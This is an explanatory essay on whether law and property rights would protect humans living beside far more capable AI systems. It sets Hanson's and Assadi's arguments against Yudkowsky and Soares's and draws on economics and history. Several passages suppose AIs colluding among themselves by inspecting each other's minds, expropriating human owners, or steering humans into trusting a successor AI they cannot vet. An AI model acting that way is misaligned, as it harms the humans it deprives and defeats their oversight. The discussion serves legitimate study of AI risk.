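# Law and Property between Agents of Very Unequal Capability

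## The question and its three meanings

Law and property rights let people who want different things, and who may not care for one another, live side by side without constantly fighting over land and tools. Historians of conquest, economists and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether these arrangements still work when some participants are far more capable than others. The economist Robin Hanson gave a short, optimistic answer in *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog essay of October 10, 2009. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the essay among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that humans can live with.

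Two conversations prompted the essay. Hanson had asked undergraduates in his law and economics class what sort of future robots they would like (he used the word for AIs and computers generally), and most chose feeble ones that would die young and have no aims of their own. He also heard from about two dozen experts at a workshop after a conference on the future of AI. Most of them would accept robots with vast abilities, but they thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

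Hanson argued by analogy with emigration. If you had to move to another country, you would want one where you could get paid for your skills, buy what you like cheaply and be fairly safe from theft and violence. You probably wouldn't choose by the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values, and you would hardly seek out sickly, slow-witted people so as to feel superior to them. He concluded that, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, we should want them to be as capable as possible, provided they keep the law. Capable robots make productive partners, and a law acceptable to both sides settles quarrels that might otherwise end in predation or revolt. If a robot gets what it wants mainly by trading, its human partners need not care much what it wants. He allowed some small exceptions, such as neighbours who share your taste in hiking trails and so crowd them, and a larger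 one, that newcomers with votes could overturn the law you prosper under.

For the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson changed the comparison to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has little to sell, so he cares more about whether the locals respect his property than whether they value his skills. Humans in this picture are rentiers, people who live on income from assets and supply no labour. Hanson expected that income to buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world, provided that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use to keep the peace with humans. Much of the later dispute is about this condition.

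*Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson's April 2010 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, explained more fully why law should matter more than values. Hanson argued that early humans had good reason to fear strangers, because their ways of keeping peace worked only among people who knew and resembled each other. Trade, contracts and treaties require much less. The parties must know what behaviour to expect and have languages that someone can translate, but they can want quite different things. He granted that people might also worry about war and theft, or about richer neighbours outbidding them, but denied that differing values are central to either worry. Shared tastes can even make the bidding worse, since people who all love sea views compete for the same houses. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he added that proving no later generation of AI could ever acquire values its elders dislike would take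 severe controls, whereas contracts in which the old pay the young have plenty of precedent. He hoped descendants would keep such contracts for fear of unravelling contract law in general, but conceded that this might not work in every scenario.

### Rules on paper and rules in force

Law, in Hanson's sense, is one kind of institution. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, Douglass North (1993) defined institutions as the constraints that humans devise to structure their dealings with one another. They consist of formal rules such as statutes and constitutions, informal norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. North likened institutions to the rules of a game, with firms, unions and political parties as the players. In his account, formal rules serve the interests of those with the bargaining power to make them, and he did not suppose that institutions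 were fair or even usually good for society as a whole.

A property right is a claim that other people recognise and someone enforces. It entitles the holder to use a thing, keep others off it and transfer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) divides the standard title to a tangible thing into four parts: a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in (as when you invite someone to dinner) and a power to transfer the whole title. Some societies have lived for millennia without private ownership of land or other major resources, but any society that wants to avoid conflict needs property rules of some kind.

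Enforcement is the part that matters most to a weak owner. In the encyclopedia's example, Jennifer owns a steel factory and decides to close it, but her employees occupy the building to keep it running. She calls the police, who evict the employees at public expense, so she doesn't have to overpower them herself.

The rule of law is a standard for how people with power should behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), its basic requirement is that officials follow settled public rules rather than their own preferences. The law should also be the same for everyone, and ordinary people should be able to find out what it requires and use the courts against abuses of power. Philosophers disagree about whether the ideal also includes respect for private property. If it concerns only the form of the rules and the procedure for applying them, a government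 could satisfy it and still take somebody's land, provided it changed the law openly and by the proper procedure. That would still be expropriation, which means taking property, by force or by a change in the law, without the owner's consent and without full compensation.

A person can therefore have a right on paper without having it in fact, or the reverse. The economics text *Economic Property Rights* defines the two separately. A legal property right is a person's authority under the law to exercise a choice over a thing. An economic property right is the person's ability to exercise that choice, measured by how likely the choice is to succeed, and it weakens whenever thieves, officials or deer in the vegetable garden are likely to interfere. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones but are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them. Squatters control land to which they have no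 title, and their control is insecure because they can expect less help from police and courts, not because they lack a deed. Conversely, someone may have every legal right to walk through Central Park at eleven at night and still be robbed.

Geoffrey Hodgson of Hertfordshire Business School objects to this vocabulary. He calls control of a resource possession and would keep the word "property" for rights that the law sanctions. The disagreement is partly about words, but both usages are useful. Hodgson's distinguishes owning a resource from merely having seized it. The economists' usage makes clear that someone with legal title may still be unable to keep the resource.

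### Order, protection and subsistence

The question of whether law and property stay effective between parties very unequal in capability has three different meanings, which writers often confuse. Law and property might keep peace and production going among the stronger parties, which can be called order. They might protect what the weaker party owns. And they might leave the weaker party enough to live on, which can be called subsistence. The economic argument that secure property makes a group richer bears most directly on order.

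The California gold rush shows order without the other two. In her chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), Andrea McDowell describes the American miners of 1848 and after as strikingly law-abiding, though they had hardly any government. Their early written codes usually limited each man to one plot, roughly ten to fifteen feet square, which he kept only while he worked it. If he stayed away too long (three days in some camps, five or more in others), anyone without a claim could take it. Americans almost never fought one another over claims, but they did use force to expel miners of other ethnic groups.

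The Americans' own claims were not fully secure. The economic study *Order Without Law?* finds that the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim-holders, and that chronic insecurity and litigation followed. Still, lawsuits are a peaceful way to handle disputes, and mining continued.

Native Californians were outside this arrangement even where the law mentioned them. The state's act of 1850, which Macmillan's *Defining Native American Rights and Limits* reprints in part, set a fine of at least fifty dollars for anyone who forcibly took an Indian from home or compelled him to work, except as the act provided. It also let Indians bring complaints before a justice of the peace. But under another section, no court could convict a white man of any offence on an Indian's testimony, so a victim with no white witness had little means of enforcing these protections.

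The exceptions were also wide. The historian James Rawls explains in PBS's *Act for the Government and Protection of Indians* that any white person could bring Indians without gainful employment before a justice of the peace as vagrants, and that the law provided for the forced labour of those it classed as loitering. The act shows a legal order that denied people a secure living of their own while serving the newcomers well enough, though it does not by itself establish who went hungry, since forced labourers may still eat. Such an order is called exclusion. It protects its stronger members from one another and leaves the weaker party unprotected.

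Protection and subsistence can also occur separately. A pet, for example, owns nothing but is fed every day, while an owner with perfect title can go hungry if he owns very little, since private property includes no promise about amounts. According to the Stanford entry on property, society undertakes to enforce owners' rights whoever holds them, and the balance between rich and poor is a separate matter for tax and welfare policy. In his reply to Chalmers, Hanson gives the example of horses, most of which could no longer earn enough to cover their keep when cars arrived. He argued that human workers in that position could fall back on savings. Because interest rates have long been high and wages are now far above subsistence, modest savings today could support many descendants if property remains secure.

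So Hanson's retirees need two things from their hosts: respect for their title and prices they can afford on their income. Evidence that very capable agents would keep order among themselves is not evidence that the retirees would get either one, unless something links the rules these agents follow with each other to the rules they follow with everyone else. Hanson's condition about using the same law is meant to provide that link.

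### Force, bargaining and coordination

"Far more capable" is also ambiguous. One agent may surpass another in force, in reasoning and bargaining, or in the ability to coordinate, and an advantage in one does not guarantee an advantage in the others. For example, Jennifer's workers could easily overpower her, but she may well have better lawyers.

A gap in force makes law harder to enforce. Jennifer's factory is safe from her employees because the police are stronger than they are. If the employees were stronger than the police, her title would depend on their goodwill or on what they stood to lose by throwing her out. The page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an extreme example. A city's founding law gives most of the property to mice and requires the human residents to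 obey the mice's decisions, which are determined by the squares of a board the mice run across. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how or when the arrangement would end, but they do claim that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. Because the mice are behind the humans in every respect, the example cannot show which gap would cause that outcome.

A gap in reasoning and bargaining ability weakens consent but not enforcement. Courts can uphold a contract exactly as written, and the weaker party can still lose by it because it didn't understand what it was signing. The same supplement gives the example of an AI that might propose that it and the humans jointly oversee the building of a new AI that both sides trust. Humans would probably be unable to design a trustworthy candidate or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. If North is right that formal rules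 follow bargaining power, this kind of gap also affects how the rules are made.

Coordination is the least familiar of the three. Without a strong outside enforcer, rules depend on each party worrying about how the others will respond to a breach, and parties who can settle everything among themselves have less to worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might be able to check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, which humans could not do, and so might reach firm agreements that exclude humans. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that superior coordination is so dangerous in itself. In his example, Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people and billions of dollars' worth of capital, while a man selling ice cream on the beach organises only himself, yet Amazon does not seize his stock. The comparison is fair for coordination but is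 little help in judging force, because Amazon and the ice-cream seller live under a state that could overpower either of them. Assadi also observes that the cases where expropriation paid often involved armed encounters between groups with no shared legal system.

### Two expectations

On one side of the dispute, Hanson, Assadi and the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, argue that shared law can protect the weaker party, because agents who own property and make contracts under common rules acquire a stake in those rules. In his summary for the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that AIs with property would be more reluctant to undermine the security of property in general, including by stealing everything humans own.

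Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if the strong keep such rules at all, they will apply them only to one another. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody considers a man a thief for collecting eggs from the hen in his barn, and that AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking ours.

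## Why secure property makes a group richer

Hanson and Assadi both rely on an older economic argument, that a group grows richer when its members can count on keeping what they own. Ownership settles who may use a thing, so people don't have to fight over it or guard it. An owner who expects to keep the harvest has a reason to plant. And because owners can sell, things tend to move to whoever will pay most for them. Economists call an outcome efficient when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Efficiency in this sense doesn't depend on how wealth is divided, so a country where one family owns everything may be efficient.

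### Bargaining over a right

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explained the part about selling with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. Suppose the first two are worth keeping under any rule, and the third would earn the rancher $2 after his other expenses (the $2 is not Coase's figure). If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he won't keep the third steer, because he would pay $3 to earn $2. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to get rid of it, and both are better off. Either way, the rancher keeps two steers. If the third steer would earn him $4 instead, he would keep it under either rule.

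The law determines who pays whom, and bargaining skill affects how much. Coase considered a strip of land on the cattle's usual route, where a crop worth $10 would cost $11 to grow, so nobody would farm it for the crop alone. But if the rancher is liable for damage, the farmer can get him to pay for an agreement to leave the strip unplanted, and Coase thought the price would depend on how shrewd each of them was. The payment shifts wealth from one to the other without changing production. A gap in bargaining ability can therefore leave the weaker party with little of the gain from a deal without making the group as a whole poorer.

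The outcome is the same under either rule only if someone first settles who holds the right, since people cannot trade a right until they know whose it is. Bargaining must also cost nothing, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. Traders face transaction costs in finding each other, making their terms known, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps it. When these costs exceed what a deal would gain, the deal doesn't happen, and the right stays with whoever the law first gave it to, even if someone else could make better use of it. Factory smoke that drifts over thousands of homes is a typical case.

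Later economists named the case of costless bargaining the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) explains in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase hadn't intended to offer a theorem, and used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction for criticising how other economists treated harmful side effects. Coase thought the starting distribution of rights often affected output, so it is a mistake to cite him for the view that it makes no difference.

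### When property rights appear

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Harold Demsetz (1967) asked why people establish ownership of some things and leave others open to all. He started from externalities, which are effects on others that a person ignores because bringing them into the decision would cost too much. He argued that property rights develop when the gain from making people take these effects into account grows larger than the cost of doing so.

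His main example came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. Where anyone may hunt anywhere, no hunter gains by sparing an animal, because somebody else will catch it. This did little harm while the Montagnais hunted mainly for food, and Leacock found no sign of private land in the record of a missionary who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them. Then the fur trade made pelts valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, families had begun to hold their own hunting territories, and an account from 1723 describes hunters marking the trees with their crests. Farther out on the Labrador Peninsula, some families hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept a tract in the middle as a reserve. Leaving land unhunted in this way is a form of investment that only makes sense for people who can keep others out.

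On the southwestern plains, by contrast, no animal had comparable commercial value before Europeans brought cattle, and the grazing herds wandered too far for anyone to keep them inside a boundary. Demsetz concluded that private hunting land there would have brought in little and taken a lot of effort to police.

The Montagnais rules also let a starving man kill and eat another's beaver, as long as he left the fur and the tail.

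The early centres of the fur trade had the oldest and most complete private territories. This correlation fits Demsetz's theory, but it doesn't rule out that contact with Europeans changed ideas of ownership in other ways. Demsetz acknowledged that a rigorous test would need much more evidence. He also took a community's taste for private ownership as given, and thought that legal change might proceed largely by trial and error.

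In his account, private ownership also reduces the number of people who have to agree. Suppose a farmer on common land wants to stop an engineer from damming the stream. He can pay the engineer to leave, but the engineer has no right to exclude others, so he can't promise that another engineer won't take his place. The farmer would have to bargain with the whole community. If the engineer owned the site, the two of them could settle the matter. However, this compares private ownership only with land that is open to all. A village that limits how many animals each family may graze has solved part of the problem without dividing the pasture.

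### One seizure and many owners

The effect of insecurity on investment is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a project costs 60 and returns 100 a year later, and that expropriators, if they come, take the whole 100 and pay nothing for it. If *p* is the probability that they come, the owner can expect 100 × (1 − *p*). He invests only if this is more than 60, so *p* has to be below 40%. At a risk of 10% he expects 90 and gains 30 on average. At 50% he expects 50 and loses 10. (This assumes that he cares only about the average. A cautious owner would give up sooner.)

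Suppose a hundred such owners all put the risk at 10%. Each project adds 40 to the group's wealth, whoever ends up with the proceeds, so together they add 4,000 a year. Then a powerful neighbour seizes one owner's 100. The seizure destroys nothing, since the 100 still exists in other hands. But if the other 99 owners conclude that they may be next and raise their estimates of the risk to 50%, they all stop investing, and the group loses 3,960 a year, almost forty times what the neighbour took. He may still think the seizure worthwhile, because he keeps the 100 and bears only part of the loss.

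How much risk owners can accept depends on their projects. A project that costs 30 and returns 100 is worth starting at any risk below 70%, so it would go ahead despite the scare. Slow projects are more vulnerable because the risk accumulates. An owner who faces a 10% chance of expropriation every year and must wait five years for his return has a 41% chance of losing it, which is enough to stop the original project. Farmers whose property is insecure will therefore give up orchards before vegetables.

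If the owner could rely on the expropriators to compensate him with at least 60, he would never lose by investing. He would also keep investing under a predictable tax of 30%, which would leave him 70.

### Russia under War Communism

Assadi's main example of how insecure property harms an economy is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and eliminated private trade. Assadi concludes that economic activity collapses when a state takes away property rights. But Russia was also in a civil war, after fighting in the First World War from 1914.

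*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates annual national income for the territory that became the Soviet Union, mostly from production records of the time. The table gives these estimates at 1913 prices, with 1913 as 100. The sector figures are calculated from the paper's rouble totals.

| Year | National income | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry |
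|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1917 | 82 | 80 | 73 | 78 |
| 1918 | 50 | 61 | 31 | 73 |
| 1919 | 43 | 53 | 17 | 49 |
| 1920 | 42 | 50 | 17 | 44 |
| 1921 | 38 | 45 | 16 | 49 |
| 1922 | 44 | 54 | 22 | 54 |
| 1927/28 | 110 | 111 | 118 | 100 |

Output in 1921 was 62% below its 1913 level. War Communism cannot have caused all of this fall, because income had already dropped by 18% in 1917, and the Bolsheviks only took power in October of that year. But income then fell by more than half from 1917 to 1921.

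To separate the effects of policy from those of the fighting, Markevich and Harrison looked at when and where output fell. It fell most steeply in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies, and mainly in the sectors that the state was nationalising. Large-scale industry lost 57% of its output that year, while small-scale industry lost 6%. When the fighting died down, the economy stayed at around 40% of its pre-war level. It began to recover in 1922, the year after the government announced its New Economic Policy, which restored markets and allowed private small industry and trade between town and country. Markevich and Harrison take this as a strong sign that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the war.

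They are probably right, but the argument from timing depends on 1918, the year with the worst records in the whole series. Transport also shrank by almost three-quarters that year, which would have hurt big factories with distant suppliers more than village workshops, whoever owned them. In the American Civil War, production in the Confederacy fell by half as well, although neither side was trying to abolish private trade.

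A peasant has no reason to grow more than he needs if the state takes the surplus. Three terrible harvests in a row ended in the famine of 1921, but historians haven't worked out how much of the shortfall was due to confiscation, how much to war and how much to the weather. War Communism therefore supports Assadi's general claim, but the 62% fall is too high an estimate of the effect of insecure property alone.

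### Expropriation and contracts across countries

A comparison of many countries avoids some of the peculiarities of revolutionary Russia. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) studied former European colonies and distinguished two kinds of protection. The first restrains governments and powerful elites from taking people's property. They measured it mainly by a score from one to seven for how tightly a country's political system constrained its executive in the 1990s. The second helps private citizens enforce contracts with each other, and they measured it chiefly by the number of formalities a creditor had to complete to collect on a bounced cheque.

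Rich countries may more easily afford good institutions, so a correlation would not show which caused the other. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked for facts of colonial history that shaped institutions but should not otherwise affect incomes today. They used whether a country had inherited English law to predict its contract rules, and the death rates European settlers had faced there to predict its protection from expropriation. In their account, Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and set up institutions that restrained rulers. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they more often built regimes to exploit the local population, and later rulers took these over. As a check, the two economists used population density in 1500, because colonisers were more likely to impose forced labour where there were many people to capture.

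Across 51 countries, one extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied estimated income per head by about 2.7 (a coefficient of 0.99 on the logarithm of income, with a standard error of 0.29). It also raised investment by nearly five percentage points of national income. Contract rules had no detectable effect on income or investment, though countries with more cumbersome procedures had smaller stock markets.

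Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that people can work around bad courts. A lender can charge more interest, or deal only with borrowers whose reputation he knows. But no one can write a contract that stops the state from seizing property, because the state enforces contracts. For the same reason, careful drafting won't protect a weaker party from whoever enforces the contract.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Without the historical variables, the same comparison gives an income difference of only about 36% per point. Acemoglu and Johnson think crude measures of institutions make this simpler estimate too low, but the larger figure is reliable only if the historical account behind it is sound.

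The main criticism targets that history. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, re-examined the settler death rates, which Acemoglu and Johnson had first used in an earlier article with James Robinson. He found that 36 of the 64 countries in that article's sample had rates taken from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign in a way that favoured the hypothesis. Once Albouy controlled for these problems, the link between mortality and expropriation risk was no longer robust, and the estimates of how expropriation risk affects income became unreliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied under the same title that he had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and that limiting the influence of extreme values made their results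 stronger.

The blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) repeats a colleague's report that many economists still distrust the data and think other theories would fit the data equally well, though the blogger hadn't examined the matter himself.

Population density in 1500 provides some independent support, since it doesn't depend on the mortality figures. Using it gives an estimate of 0.88 across 60 countries, close to the original, but dense settlement could have affected modern incomes in other ways too. On this evidence, protection from expropriation probably matters a good deal for prosperity, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

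### Whose property has to be secure

A group gains from having secure owners, but that doesn't mean any particular party must be one of them. To show how private land improves on common land, Demsetz imagined giving plots of random size to randomly chosen people. The new owners would take better care of the soil and game than the community had, even though other people received no land.

Demsetz's starker example is slavery. One law might give a worker the right to his freedom, so that an employer has to pay enough to attract him. Another might give the employer title to him as a slave, who can then offer to buy his freedom out of what he expects to earn as a free man. Demsetz reasoned that if bargaining is costless and the law allows it, labour ends up in the same uses under both laws, though different people end up rich, so even an allocation reached by force alone can be efficient.

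The historical evidence has the same gap. A country can restrain its rulers well enough to prosper while a weaker group inside it has little protection. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the United States as one of the colonies that quickly developed secure property rights, yet California's miners respected one another's claims and drove other people off.

Soviet history after 1929 is a harder case for Assadi, because the people expropriated were producers. Stalin's government stripped the countryside of grain, and famine in the early 1930s contributed to between 5.5 and 6.5 million premature deaths. Productivity fell in farming and industry. Yet total production did not collapse as it had in 1918, and it grew quickly from 1933 to 1937. Markevich and Harrison point out that the state was still intact and could keep soldiers and industrial workers alive with food taken from peasants and forced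 labourers, who died. Although the economy had only just returned to its pre-1913 trend by 1937, a strong enough state could take a great deal from a weaker group and keep the factories running.

Expropriating rentiers puts even less production at risk. A block of flats might earn 100 a year for an owner who only collects the rent. If a government seizes the building and keeps the same caretaker, it still earns 100. Demsetz regarded the shareholders of a large corporation as essentially lenders, because its managers make most of the decisions. The corporation could likewise go on working as before if its shares were seized, although it might have trouble selling shares in future.

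Some of the possible losses would come later. The old owner might have reinvested part of the rent, though the new one may reinvest more. People who are still working may also save less if they expect to lose their savings when they retire. That deterrent can be powerful in a society where workers later live on income from their property. It would mostly disappear in Hanson's later period if machines did all the work, because the humans would have already done their saving and the machines would not expect to become human retirees.

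Assadi maintains that expropriating humans who live purely on their assets would still weaken property rights and so threaten the AIs themselves. In the example of the hundred owners, this would happen only if the other 99 raised their estimates of the risk of seizure above 40%. If they see the victim as a special case and raise their estimates only from 10% to 15%, they all keep investing and the group's output stays the same. With a more realistic mix of projects, a few owners would stop investing, but the seizers might still gain more than they lose.

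## How rules hold without a ruler, and why rough equality matters

When Jennifer's employees occupied her factory, she could call the police. If the police had wanted the factory for themselves, she would have needed somebody to stop the police, and then somebody to stop that person. The chain has to end with people who keep the rules because each does better that way, given what the others will do. Economists call such rules self-enforcing. Whether a weak owner can rely on them depends largely on what the others could do to a strong party who broke them.

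### Property as a convention

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that property can begin without a promise. People come into conflict over possessions, he thought, because there are too few to satisfy everyone and because they are as useful to a thief as to their owner. Each person does better to leave other people's goods alone, provided they do the same for him. Once people see this, and see that others see it too, a convention gradually develops, much as languages and money did. Hume compared it to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised to. He thought kindness to strangers was far too weak to restrain greed, but that greed can lead people to restrain themselves, because they end up with more under the convention than without it.

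But the two rowers need each other. A man who could row the boat just as fast alone would have no such reason to keep time with his partner.

In the 1970s and early 1980s the biologist John Maynard Smith showed that a similar rule can spread among animals that do not plan. In his hawk–dove game, two animals want the same thing, such as a nest site. Suppose an animal gains 10 points for winning the site and loses 30 for being injured. Hawks fight until one is injured. Doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. When two evenly matched hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, so each loses 10 on average.

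Maynard Smith then added an animal he called the bourgeois, which fights for what it already holds and gives way when another animal got there first. If every animal behaves like this and is the owner half the time, there are no injuries and each averages 5 per meeting. A hawk in this population gains 10 as an owner but loses 10 on average as an intruder, so it averages 0. A dove averages 2.5, because it shares what it holds and gets nothing when it intrudes, so neither hawks nor doves can spread. Owners keep their sites even though owning one doesn't make them stronger. Being there first serves as a focal point, an arrangement that each follows because it expects the others to.

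The calculation changes when the intruder is the better fighter. If it wins a fraction *q* of its fights, it gains an average of 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*) by challenging an owner who resists, which is positive only when *q* is above 75%. An intruder that wins six fights in ten would lose 6 on average, so it still does better to look for an empty site. One that wins nine in ten would gain 6 on average. An owner who resisted that intruder would lose 26 on average, so the owner does better to leave, and the stronger animal takes the site.

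The owner-keeps rule therefore survives some inequality, but how much depends on what the intruder risks as well as how often it wins. If the intruder had armour that reduced the harm of its injuries from 30 to 1, it would gain by attacking even if it won only one fight in five.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Neighbours usually meet again, so they can punish a thief without fighting him on the spot. They can stop trading with him, for example, or refuse to help him later.

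Suppose a party gets *R* in every period in which it keeps the rules. A seizure brings it *T* once, but afterwards the others punish it and it gets only *P* per period. Let *w* be its weight on the future, which is the value it puts today on getting 1 next period. This weight is below 1, and it is lower if the party is impatient or the relationship may soon end. Seizing gains the party *T* − *R* now and costs it *R* − *P* in every later period. That series of losses is worth *w*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *w*) today. The party keeps the rules if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to:

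*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Suppose *T* = 20 and *R* = 10. If punishment cuts the party's income to 2, it keeps the rules at any weight of 0.56 (10/18) or more. If punishment cuts its income only to 9, it keeps them only at a weight of 0.91 (10/11) or more. If it still gets 10 under the harshest punishment the others can impose, the formula requires a weight of 1, which no party has.

Patience can make up for a larger temptation. With *T* at 100 and *P* at 2, a party with a weight of 0.92 would still keep the rules. But patience can't make up for a lack of punishment. If *P* equals *R*, planning further ahead gives a party no more reason to hold back. For a party that can go on seizing things, *P* may even be above *R*. So the most important fact about a stronger party is whether anyone can still make it worse off.

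Meeting the condition makes good conduct possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone expects everyone else to steal no matter what, stealing is each person's best response, however patient they are.

The formula is the same no matter who punishes the thief, so a victim too weak to do it may still be safe if other people will.

### Citizens against a sovereign

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated restraining a government as a coordination problem among its citizens. Officials respect rights when it is in their interest, which it is if citizens would act together against a violation. Citizens find it hard to act together because they are in different positions, and what hurts some of them may benefit others.

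*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) assigns payoffs to Weingast's game. A leader faces two responders, A and B. When he robs one of them, the victim loses 6 but the leader gains only 3, because half the loot is wasted. A responder who resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both resist. If the leader robs both, each has good reason to resist if the other does. So he robs only A and gives B 1 of his 3. In a single round, a selfish B accepts this and doesn't resist. A expects this, so A doesn't resist either.

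If the game continues indefinitely, A and B can protect each other. Suppose that once either of them lets a robbery pass, everyone expects the leader to rob both in every later round without resistance. B loses 2 now if she gives up the bribe and resists, but she loses 6 in every later round if she lets the leader rob A. She stands by A if she values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff now. The leader knows this and robs nobody. But the same game can also settle into a pattern where the leader robs A in every round and B always takes her share.

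Weingast applied his argument to England's Glorious Revolution. Charles II had moved against the Whigs with Tory support. James II threatened Tory interests too, and in 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to bring an army over. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king was not allowed to do. A public list is useful because citizens who would all resist a serious violation may still disagree about what counts as one.

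In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extended this idea to law in general. They describe how ordinary people can enforce the law, for instance by refusing to cooperate with offenders, while a legal institution identifies which conduct to punish. They argue that this works only if the law has features such as stability, openness, clarity and universality. If stronger members need the weak to help with enforcement, the weak have some influence over the rules. But if the strong can enforce the rules alone, they don't have this reason to include anyone else.

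Cason and Mui tested the game on students who played for money, including 378 who played repeated versions. Some leaders began by trying to rob both responders at once, but the responders defeated 69% of these attempts in the first ten rounds. Leaders then shifted to robbing one responder and benefiting the other, which accounted for more than 95% of the robberies after the tenth round.

Repetition helped, but without communication the leaders still divided the responders at least half the time. They also punished beneficiaries who resisted. Among the eight-round games in which the leader kept robbing people for most of the game, nine opened with a round in which only the beneficiary resisted. In eight of those nine, the leader made her the next victim. When the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels each round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, beneficiaries resisted more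 often.

Letting the responders privately tell each other what they intended to do helped more, and reduced robberies substantially, although nothing bound them to do what they said. In a further experiment, reported in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when responders could write freely to each other instead of sending restricted messages. The pattern seems to hold for groups as well as individuals. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced single players with groups and found the same rates of robbery and resistance.

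However, leaders who can see the responders' messages use them to choose whom to rob. A stronger party that was very good at working out who was plotting against it could undo much of what communication achieves. In all these games, the two responders together are also strong enough to stop the leader, and coordination would not protect either of them from a leader who could beat both at once.

### Merchants without an army

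A medieval ruler strong enough to protect foreign traders was also strong enough to rob them, and if traders stayed away for fear of robbery, both sides lost. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds emerged to solve it. Guilds gave merchants a way to punish rulers without fighting them, so rulers could make promises that foreign merchants believed.

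Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains why a merchant acting alone has little influence over a ruler. The more trade a town has, the less each additional merchant's future taxes matter to the ruler. Suppose he collects 1 a year from each of a hundred merchants and could seize goods worth 20 from any of them. If he seizes one merchant's goods, he gets 119 that year instead of 100. If only the victim stays away afterwards, the ruler still gets 99 a year, and he keeps his promise not to seize goods only if he values next year's income at least 95% as much as this year's (19/20). If all hundred stay away, he gets nothing in later years, and valuing next year's income 16% as much is enough (19/119).

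Merchants could sometimes boycott a ruler without a formal organisation. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders from the Maghreb a tariff of 10%, although Islamic law specified 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he gave way.

But a boycott also gives merchants a reason to break it. When most traders have left, those who remain become more valuable to the ruler, so he can credibly promise to treat them well. Greif concludes that a guild had to be able to punish its own members. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a ban on trading with a town could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others. In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, German towns stopped exporting food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut them out of every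 German trading office abroad.

In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants in Bruges moved their trade to Aardenburg in protest at their treatment. They came back two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose office in the city had no power over merchants at home. By 1307 the German towns had learned to discipline one another. They boycotted Bruges for two years without the other foreign merchants, and the city honoured the charters that followed. When they imposed another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to split them by offering privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

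Greif's explanation fits this sequence well, though Bruges may have treated the Italians better simply because it valued their trade more. Economists disagree about what the guilds needed to be effective. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but didn't need an internal way to enforce embargoes.

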